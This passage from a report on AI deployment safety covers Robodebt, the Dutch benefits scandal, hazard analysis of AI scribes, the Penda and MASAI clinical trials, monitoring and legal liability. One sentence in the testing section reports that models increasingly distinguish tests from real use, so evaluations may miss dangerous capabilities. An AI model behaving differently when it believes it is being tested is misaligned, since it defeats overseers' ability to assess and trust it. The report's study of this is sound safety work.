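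Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. This does not follow from the claim that safety belongs to whole systems, because that claim applies equally to narrow models. A clinic can still test whether its own use of a general-purpose model is safe. Dobbe is also concerned that nobody fully understands these models and that their builders are often far removed from their users. That is a good reason to prefer a simpler tool where one does the job, but it does not show that every use of a general-purpose model is unsafe.

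### Five traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst and colleagues, describes five "traps" that computer scientists fall into when they leave out the social setting of a problem.

The framing trap is to study only the model when the outcome depends on a larger system. Someone who examined only Virginia's risk scores would not know that judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores. The portability trap is to assume that a tool built for one setting will suit another. A hospital would fall into this trap if it copied another hospital's alert threshold for Epic's second sepsis model.

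The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of a concept such as fairness. COMPAS roughly met one fairness formula and failed another, but neither result could show whether courts treated defendants fairly. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the people around it. Such a change may explain why the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas without their software.

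The solutionism trap is to assume that the best answer must involve technology. If a ward has too few nurses to respond to the sepsis alerts it already gets, hiring another nurse may save more lives than buying a better model.

Reinmund and colleagues criticise the view that such failures result from designers' poor understanding of social life. Designers may understand a clinic well and still be unable to build software flexible enough for it. Users also put tools to new uses. In an English programme to prevent falls among older people, staff tried to use the factors behind a model's predictions to decide which services to recommend. The factors helped to predict falls, but the services could not change them.

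### Six lessons from earlier disasters

Kroll and colleagues looked for organisational causes that recur in well-known disasters and found six that they think AI developers have not learned from.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Operators and regulators of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s, discounted early incidents because they trusted the design. |
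| Incentives | Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX had worked in a military aircraft, but it did not tell pilots about important differences. Fatal crashes followed. |
| Permanent rush | The US Navy cut safety work from the overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to return it to service sooner, and later lost it. |
| No bad news | A stress test at Silicon Valley Bank revealed a weakness to rising interest rates. The bank changed the model's assumptions, and collapsed about two and a half years later. |
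| Trust in safe components | Investigators of the Chernobyl disaster found no specific component failure. |
| Passing responsibility down | An Uber self-driving car killed a woman with a bicycle in 2018, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. |

Chernobyl is a debatable example, because the reactor's control rods had a dangerous design flaw. But several of the other causes have parallels in healthcare and law. Ontario's procurement agency, for instance, gave vendors of AI scribes little incentive to be accurate.

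The list is more useful for suggesting questions than for predicting accidents. Kroll and colleagues chose disasters that had already happened, and investigators can find rushed work and an ignored warning in almost any disaster. To learn how much these conditions raise the risk, researchers would also have to study organisations that rushed and ignored warnings but had no disaster.

### Robodebt

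Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a clear example of software that did what its designers intended and harmed people on a huge scale. It was simple automation rather than AI. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the public inquiry's description of it as "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its defined actions. Anyone with access to those rules could have read them.

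People on Australian benefits had to report their income every fortnight, because the amount they received depended on it. According to Information Age, the Department of Human Services took each person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two differed, the system automatically raised a debt.

This works for someone who earns the same amount all year. But suppose a student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. The student earns nothing while claiming, so every payment is correct. But averaging the student's A$16,900 in earnings over 26 fortnights gives A$650 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to A$250. Over the 13 fortnights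 of payments, the calculation produces a debt of A$3,250 that the student does not owe.

Such cases were common. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explains on the website Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Carney (2026) writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that government departments already held data contradicting the assumption of steady earnings.

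The scheme was also unlawful. The law required the department to use people's actual income each fortnight, and an average was not evidence of that. The department also reversed the burden of proof by making people show that they did not owe the money. Carney reports that the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some went without food and some died by suicide. In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, and the total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion.

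The software's arithmetic was correct, but automation made the scheme faster and larger and removed people who might have noticed a mistake. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the scheme grew from a limited release of automated notices to more than 20,000 a week by late 2016. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the inquiry called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". But an official who did the same sum by hand and sent the same letter would still have claimed money that the person might not have owed.

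Officials and ministers also kept the scheme going after they had reason to stop it. It faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Schneider notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that, according to the commission's report, the scheme was known from its inception to be inconsistent with social security law. Whiteford (2021) argues that the government ignored evidence as early as 2017 that the scheme was unlawful.

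The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, most of which concern organisations rather than software. It recommended, for example, that departments attach any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a change in the law, and that frontline staff have a way to raise problems with managers. It also recommended that officials either finish a draft of legal advice within three months or record why they did not.

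### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case did involve a learning algorithm, which makes it harder to separate the software's part from everything else. The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. Parents receive the money in advance, and the tax authorities later work out what they were entitled to. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that in 2013 the authorities introduced a "risk classification model", which scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave applicants without it higher risk scores.

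When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their payments and a civil servant investigated. The civil servant could not see why the model had given them a high score. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

What happened next depended mostly on rules unrelated to the model. A missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own share was enough for the authorities to demand back everything they had paid, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. Poorer families often had the largest debts because they had received the most money.

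The authorities also had a financial motive, since they had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection. Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble, but those in charge took years to acknowledge the scandal. It affected tens of thousands of parents, some of whom lost their jobs or homes, and the government resigned in January 2021.

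Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. It contributed mainly by influencing whom the authorities investigated. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as others to be selected for checks, counting all selection methods together.

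A hypothetical example shows how much a fairer model could have changed. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 parents are of foreign descent, and officials investigate 1,000 parents in all. If parents of foreign descent are twice as likely as other parents to be investigated, about 333 of those investigated are of foreign descent and 667 are not. If selection is random, the figures are 200 and 800. Random selection therefore shifts about 133 investigations from parents of foreign descent to other parents. This removes the discrimination in selection, but 1,000 parents still risk losing everything over a missing signature under the same rules.

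Under milder rules, most families could have repaid a small overpayment, but the authorities would still have treated some parents with more suspicion because of their nationality, which is a harm in itself. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for discriminatory processing of data on dual nationality, according to an article reproduced by the Maryland General Assembly. Discrimination remained a concern in May 2026, when a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of that risk, NL Times (2026) reported.

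### Objections to the strong thesis

A good objection to the weak thesis is that it is true of every technology and therefore empty. Bridges, for example, also depend on people. The strong thesis is more informative because it applies to some technologies more than others. An engineer can choose a steel bolt from a table of tested strengths, because manufacturers have standardised bolts and engineers can calculate the load on each one, but nobody can yet look up how a sepsis model will perform on a particular ward.

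Another objection is that better models have prevented harm without any social reform. OpenAI's update to Whisper, for example, greatly reduced invented text in the recordings that researchers retested, and clinicians did not have to change how they worked. Epic's second sepsis model is also far better than its first. Technical work can therefore make people safer, and Kroll and colleagues say that they do not dismiss it. But a better model helps only where people adopt it, and many healthcare organisations kept using Epic's first model after the second came out. The strong thesis is also about how to establish that a system is safe, which even a large drop in errors does not settle.

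The sociotechnical argument may also spread blame so widely that nobody is accountable. If law, incentives, software and culture all contributed to a harm, each person involved can blame the others. Amnesty International cites a Dutch news article about the benefits scandal whose headline translates as "Tens of thousands of victims, but no perpetrators".

Studying the whole system can reveal people whom a narrower investigation would miss. An investigator who looked only at the last step of Robodebt would have found a computer and perhaps a call centre worker. The Royal Commission examined ministers, senior officials and government lawyers. Kroll and colleagues recommend assigning clear responsibility for each decision and investigating failures without making individual blame the main remedy. The objection is still fair when a report concludes only that "the system" failed.

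The last objection is that the thesis offers no measurable test, because two hospitals can compare their AUCs but can't put a number on "organisational culture". But researchers can measure the results of a whole system. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or their usual sources and counted how many made the right decision. The strong thesis would be hard to defend if tests of models alone regularly predicted such results. They did not in that study, where the models did far better alone than people did with the models' help.

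The objection is stronger against explanations that rely on culture. Kroll and colleagues warn that managers cannot install a safety culture like software, and that appointing an official critic does little if colleagues treat the criticism as a formality. They may well be right, but that makes it hard to say in advance what an organisation with a good culture would look like, or to show that culture prevented an accident.

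### Which single change would have prevented the harm?

Asking which single change would have prevented each harm can make the debate more concrete. The table gives plausible answers, though nobody can rerun the events to check them.

| Harm | Technical change | Organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| The care management score underrated Black patients' needs | Predicting health as well as cost, which removed 84% of the excess illness | Comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score before using it |
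| Lawyers in *Withers* cited nonexistent cases | Software that blocks citations it cannot find | Having someone look up every case before filing |
| Detroit police arrested Robert Williams | Possibly a more accurate match | Requiring evidence other than his appearance |
| A man poisoned himself with sodium bromide | A health warning, or a question about why he wanted to replace chloride | None obvious, because he acted alone |
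| Robodebt raised false debts | None that used only yearly income | Obtaining fortnightly pay records before claiming a debt |
| Dutch parents lost everything over small errors | None, because a fairer model would have selected other parents | Reclaiming only the amount overpaid |

In the first two cases, either kind of change would probably have prevented most or all of the harm. The harm needed both a flawed output and a failure to catch it, so it makes little sense to ask whether the cause was technical or organisational. The best remedy is whichever change is cheaper and more dependable. Software that blocks nonexistent citations may be more dependable than telling lawyers to check, since lawyers can get tired or skip the task before a deadline, but it would not catch a real case that a lawyer had misdescribed.

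The other cases differ more in what would have prevented them. Robodebt and the ruin of Dutch families needed organisational changes, while the bromide poisoning probably needed a technical one. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that every AI failure is mainly organisational, or the claim that every one is mainly technical.

The test can mislead if the proposed change is too vague or assumes that people would behave perfectly. More careful lawyers would prevent almost every false citation, but "lawyers should be more careful" does not describe anything a firm could do. Adopting a policy is not enough either, since the city's law firm in *Withers* already had one. The change would have to be something like a second person who must confirm each citation before the firm can file.

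Some harms also have more than one sufficient cause, so no single change would prevent them. Suppose a hospital's sepsis model misses a patient on a ward with too few nurses to respond to an alert. Fixing only one of these problems would not save the patient. If we applied the test to one change at a time, we would wrongly conclude that neither the model nor the staffing mattered.

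## Testing and monitoring a whole deployment

A hospital has to test a model, a ward and its staff together to know whether they work well together, and few hospitals have done so. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes a search for trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. The researchers could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and found that just three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

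### What each kind of test can show

| Test | Question it can answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Which model does best on a fixed set of questions? | Local patients, staff and equipment |
| Validation on local records | Would the model have been right about this hospital's past patients? | Data that arrive late, and clinicians' reactions |
| Silent trial | Is the model right about current patients, using live data? | Clinicians' reactions |
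| Randomised trial | Do patients do better with the system than without it? | Very rare harms, other settings and later versions |
| Monitoring in use | Has anything changed since launch? | What would have happened without the system |

Benchmarks may also be getting less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous capability.

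In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on current patients and records its outputs but does not act on them. An NHS evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hid the software's findings from radiologists and used the results to help prepare a safety case, a documented argument that a deployment is acceptably safe. Hiding the findings ruled out automation bias during the evaluation, so the evaluation could not measure how much there would be once radiologists saw them.

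The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that Melissa McCradden, who leads a project on silent trials, would like them to be mandatory. Hospitals would first need to agree on what a silent trial involves. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee clinical AI, cites a finding that silent trials have no formal guidance and that researchers use different terms and report different things.

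### A hazard analysis of discharge summaries

A hospital can look for dangers before it has any test results. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), set out in Leveson and John Thomas's *STPA Handbook*, starts with the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss in the worst conditions. "The model hallucinates" describes a possible cause of a hazard in one component, so it is not itself a hazard. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA for AI, which is harder to analyse because its workings are opaque and its capabilities uncertain.

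Suppose a hospital introduces an AI scribe that drafts discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. The loss to prevent is a patient dying or becoming ill from wrong treatment after going home. The hazard is that the people treating the patient rely on a summary that lists the wrong medicines, allergies or follow-up plan.

The next step is to map who controls what. The scribe produces the draft, and the hospital doctor controls the final text and decides when to sign it. Managers control the scribe's settings, the rules for signing and how many summaries each doctor must finish in a shift. The family doctor controls later prescriptions. Family doctors also need an easy way to report errors to the hospital. Without one, a family doctor may correct a wrong dose while the scribe goes on making the same mistake.

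Leveson and Thomas list four ways an action can be unsafe: someone fails to take it, takes it when it is dangerous, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. The table applies this list to the scribe.

| Unsafe action | When it is dangerous | Constraint it implies |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe enters a wrong dose | The dose changed during the stay, and the notes contain both figures | The software must take doses from the current prescription and block signing if the text differs |
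| The scribe omits an allergy | The family doctor might prescribe that drug | The software must copy the allergy list into every summary and never present a blank as "no allergies" |
| The doctor signs without reading | The draft contains an error | The doctor must check medicines and allergies before signing, and managers must allow time for it |
| The hospital sends the summary late | The family doctor renews an old prescription first | The summary must arrive before the next prescription is due |
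| Managers stop auditing after a month | A later update changes the drafts | Audits must continue for as long as the hospital uses the scribe |

The third constraint is the weakest, because a doctor can tick a box without reading anything. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that people will obey a command. A hospital could measure the problem before launch by planting errors in practice drafts and counting how many its doctors catch.

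The safety of AI-drafted notes depends heavily on how many errors doctors catch before signing them. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital paperwork, describes a pilot in which 5.3% of 356 AI-drafted notes contained an error that could have done serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, doctors who caught 90% of the errors would sign about 5 dangerous notes in every 1,000, and doctors who caught 40% would sign about 32. The review also describes rehabilitation discharge summaries that took a median of 10 minutes with AI, down from 23. Of 11 summaries checked for safety, 9 contained at least one error that a therapist needed to verify.

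Automatic checks on doses and allergies would miss some errors, so someone still has to read the text. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, for example, an AI summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate". STPA also doesn't predict how often these errors will happen or whether the constraints will work, so the hospital still needs trials.

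### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to a language model, GPT-4o, at several points during a visit. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one comes with optional advice. A red warning stays on the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer still makes every decision.

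*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to use the tool. Physicians who did not know which visits involved AI rated the notes from a random sample of visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

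Access to the tool alone did not produce these gains. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which was not statistically significant. Clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red warnings unresolved as the other group, whose visits the tool checked without showing them the warnings. By watching clinicians at work, Penda's staff found that advice arrived too late to use because the system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. They rewrote the code so that a response took under three seconds on average. They also coached clinicians and showed each one how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning then dropped to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

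The physicians rated notes rather than watching the visits, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so care may have improved less than the ratings suggest. OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its staff co-wrote it. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A silent trial protects patients from a tool's bad advice but also withholds its good advice, as two deaths illustrate. A young adult with chest pain died after a visit during which the silent tool issued several red warnings that the clinician could not see. In the AI group, an infant died after the tool recommended oxygen, at a time when its warnings did not always appear on the screen.

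In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. Their trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

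The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, perhaps because patients in the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. With or without the adjustment, the trial did not establish that the tool helped patients recover. The results make a large benefit unlikely but do not rule out a small one.

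Experts who reviewed 1,000 red warnings judged 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and not at all in 23%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. This may have reduced the tool's effect, but it is probably closer to how most clinics would use it.

Treatment failure within two weeks is also a narrow measure. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping identify an infant's heart defect. One such diagnosis could matter more than dozens of slightly better prescriptions, but it would hardly change the trial's result. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

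### Breast screening in Sweden

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram for risk, marked suspicious areas, and sent low-scoring mammograms to one radiologist and high-scoring ones to two. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to this system or to the usual two readers.

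| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. They tend to be aggressive, so a system that missed more of them would be dangerous even if it found more cancers overall. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

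ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so they succeeded, though not by much.

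The rise in sensitivity was significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the extra 65 would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused symptoms, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers a real benefit more likely because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

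Several features of the deployment may have contributed to its success. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI's risk scores determined which ones a second radiologist also read. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, whereas the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were the most likely to follow wrong suggestions. All the clinics used the same type of mammography machine and the same AI system. A clinic that used the same software without radiologists could not rely on these results.

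### What hospitals and courts check

Many hospitals do much less. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) found in a 2023 survey that, of the US hospitals using predictive models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked them for bias. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* draws on a survey that also asks about monitoring after launch, but again only for predictive AI. By 2025 more US hospitals had adopted generative AI than predictive AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

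Courts mostly add checks after something has gone wrong, such as Judge Wingate's second reviewer and Florida's rule on verifying citations. These are the kind of constraints that STPA produces, but they do not measure how many false citations still get through. A court could estimate this by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. Some courts have gone further and taken part in randomised trials, as in Wisconsin.

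### Harm that goes unreported

In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices to the FDA. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. These reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because many incidents go unreported and the FDA's database does not record how often each device is used.

The reports that do arrive can be hard to interpret. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 FDA reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them, and another 148 contained too little information to tell. Clinicians also can't report that a model missed something if they never notice it.

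Penda's figures suggest how much safety reports can miss. Over ten weeks, staff filed 12 reports, 7 about patients in the AI group and 5 about the others. Yet the physicians who rated the notes found treatment errors in about half of the visits. Most of those errors probably did no lasting harm, but the reports cannot measure how often clinicians make mistakes. The count of 7 against 5 also does not show that the tool made care more dangerous.

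The AI Incident Database, a public collection, relies largely on news coverage, and a wrongful arrest is much more likely to make the news than an allergy missing from a discharge summary. As with Charlotin's database of court decisions, a rise in the number of entries does not necessarily mean that harm has become more likely.

### Bias audits in New York City

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers who use some hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before they use it. Employers must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same ratio as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule of thumb, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool picks good employees or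 what recruiters do with its scores.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking New York City's Local Law 144, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer can conclude that it needs no audit because a recruiter weighs other factors more heavily, and an outsider usually cannot check.

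The city's enforcement also found few violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. A low number of recorded violations therefore does not show that most employers comply, let alone that few use biased tools.

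### When the model changes before the results arrive

Testing a whole deployment takes time, and developers release new models every few months. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. When the trial of AI Consult appeared in 2026, OpenAI had released several models newer than GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for a particular time.

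Delaying a tool to test it can also be dangerous. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, write that physicians are adopting generative AI faster than health systems can evaluate it. If a hospital takes two years to test a tool, its doctors may meanwhile use chatbots that it has not tested.

Arguably, much of what a trial reveals does not depend on the model. Penda learned that warnings had to arrive within seconds and that clinicians needed coaching to act on them, and both lessons would probably hold for a newer model. But a better model can change how people behave, for example by making them less careful, so the old results do not fully apply to it.

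Staged release lets a hospital start sooner while putting fewer patients at risk. Penda audited 100 cases from an early version, tested the next version internally, then gave it to half of its clinicians. The audit found no harmful advice, but with so few cases the true rate could still have been about 3%. That would be too high for a tool used at every clinic, so it made sense to keep checking as the rollout grew.

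A deployer can also lock the model version, so that it keeps using the model it tested until it has tested a replacement. Patients, equipment and clinical practice can still change while the version is locked. Locking can also keep a poor model in use, as it did at the organisations that kept Epic's first sepsis model after the second came out.

Continuous sampling can detect a change for the worse without a new trial. Suppose a hospital checks 100 randomly chosen notes a week, and 1% normally contain a serious error, so it can expect about 4 such notes in four weeks. If it investigates whenever it finds 9 or more, it will get a false alarm in about 2% of four-week periods. If an update triples the error rate, the hospital has about an 85% chance of noticing within four weeks.

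Sampling is much less effective for rare errors. If one note in 10,000 contains a fatal dose, the hospital would have to check about 30,000 notes for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take nearly six years at 100 notes a week. Software that compares every dose with the prescription is a better safeguard against such errors.

These methods are better suited to updating a system that has already been through a trial than to introducing a new use. If a hospital moves from a model that drafts notes to one that recommends drugs, errors can affect patients differently, and the hospital can learn little about those effects from the old trial. There is also little evidence on how well the methods work in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers recommending clear ownership, reporting channels and plans for retiring models, but few that documented how organisations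 actually monitor, adapt or retire them.

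## Who is responsible for the harm

Even a carefully tested AI system may harm someone. People who then ask who is responsible may mean who caused the harm, who deserves blame or who has to pay.

The person who causes harm, the person who deserves blame for it and the person who must pay compensation can be different people. A laboratory manager who switches to a new troponin test can make a model's predictions unreliable without knowing that the model exists, and so cause harm without deserving blame. An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer chose and trained the employee well. A doctor who signs a note without reading it deserves blame, but owes nobody compensation if the note happens to be correct.

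Blame depends on what a person knew and could have done. Liability, the legal duty to pay, has purposes beyond assigning blame, such as compensating victims and giving those who could prevent future accidents a reason to do so.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The care management score raises the same problem. Its developer chose to predict cost, the industry judged such products by their cost forecasts, and hospitals decided what a high score would lead to. As far as anyone knows, none of them meant to disadvantage Black patients. Thompson argued that individuals can still be held responsible for what they contributed, and that one person's share does not shrink because someone else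 also did wrong.

Blame can also fall on one person who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

A person can be at fault and still take more of the blame than their control over the system justifies. The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 is a common example. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking away from the road, so the charge had some basis. But Uber had assigned the driver to watch a machine that rarely needed help, a task people do badly, and federal investigators also criticised the company's safety culture.

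Carmakers once benefited from a similar habit of blaming the operator. According to Kroll and colleagues, the industry promoted the view that crashes were isolated incidents caused by reckless drivers. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Ralph Nader argued that all of society shared responsibility, including the companies that designed the cars.

### When people can see a malfunction coming

The International AI Safety Report describes malfunctions as causing unintended harm. Dobbe objects that it does not make clear whose intentions matter. A user may not know that a model invents sources, but once a malfunction has occurred repeatedly, the system's developers can foresee it. Dobbe argues that those who develop or deploy the system are then responsible for preventing the resulting harm, and that lay users should not have to do so in safety-critical settings.

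Lack of intent does not excuse a driver who hits a cyclist while texting. Similarly, a company that sells legal AI may not intend its product to invent court cases, but it can no longer claim to be surprised when this happens, because the problem has been public knowledge since *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023.

An organisation may have the information to foresee a failure even if its leaders do not. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals in its boosters could fail in the cold, but that knowledge was scattered across many teams. Kroll and colleagues argue that this is typical of famous disasters, and that people usually knew about the risks beforehand but did not act on them.

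However, foreseeing a harm is not enough to make someone negligent. Surgeons can foresee that some of their patients will die. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that not taking a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Courts rarely calculate this, but the formula shows how two parties can be negligent at once.

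Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and a lawyer needs five minutes to look up each one. At $300 an hour, the check costs $500. If 1% of AI-assisted briefs contain an invented case, and each such brief does $100,000 of harm on average, the expected harm is $1,000 per brief. The check costs less than that, so a lawyer who skips it is negligent. Suppose the software company could also add a filter that costs $2 per brief and removes 80% of the invented cases. The filter would prevent $800 of expected harm per brief, so the company is negligent to leave it out.

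If the company adds the filter, the remaining expected harm is only $200, so the formula no longer requires the lawyer's $500 check. Court rules still require it, which is sensible while lawyers have no reliable way to measure how well a filter works.

Foreseeing a malfunction can also help a developer, who can then warn users about it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The journalist had access to the real legal complaint and soon established that the answer was false, but a warning is much less useful to someone who cannot check the answer.

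### A lawyer, a nurse and a patient

Defenders of the present arrangement argue that professionals accept a duty to verify AI outputs when they take up their work, and that they are best placed to do it. A software company does not know which client a brief is for and cannot see the patient. Professionals might also check less if companies carried all the responsibility.

A lawyer who files a case invented by an AI system deserves blame for it. The lawyer has training and access to the published law, can find out within minutes whether a case exists, and can choose not to file. Such a lawyer is hardly a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. A vendor that advertised its product as free of hallucinations deserves some blame as well.

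The case for blaming a nurse who follows a wrong sepsis alert is weaker than the case for blaming the hospital. Suppose the hospital's protocol requires a nurse to start a set of tests and call a doctor within an hour of an alert, and another patient deteriorates while the nurse is busy with a false alarm. The nurse could examine the patient who triggered the alert and suspect that it was wrong, but a nurse who ignored a correct alert would probably be in more trouble than one who followed a false one. The hospital chose the alert threshold, the protocol and the number of nurses on the ward, and only the hospital could have learned that seven in eight alerts were false.

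A duty to verify also assumes that people can do it, but even very experienced radiologists often missed wrong AI suggestions. If most competent professionals would have missed the same error, it is hard to blame the individual who did, and easier to blame an organisation that relied on that person to catch it.

A patient who trusts a chatbot hasn't accepted any such duty. The man who ate sodium bromide made some choices of his own, but a developer can expect people to ask about their diets and act on the answers. How much blame OpenAI deserves depends on the conversation, which his doctors never saw.

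### Professional duty and medical negligence

In US federal courts, the duty to verify comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By signing a document, a lawyer certifies that its legal arguments have support in the law, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. Whoever signs has this duty, which is why the local lawyers in *Withers* were in trouble for briefs they had not written. A judge applying Rule 11 considers the people who filed the document and does not decide whether the software company was also at fault.

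Responsibility can extend to managers. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London said heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical measures to make sure lawyers comply with their duties when using AI.

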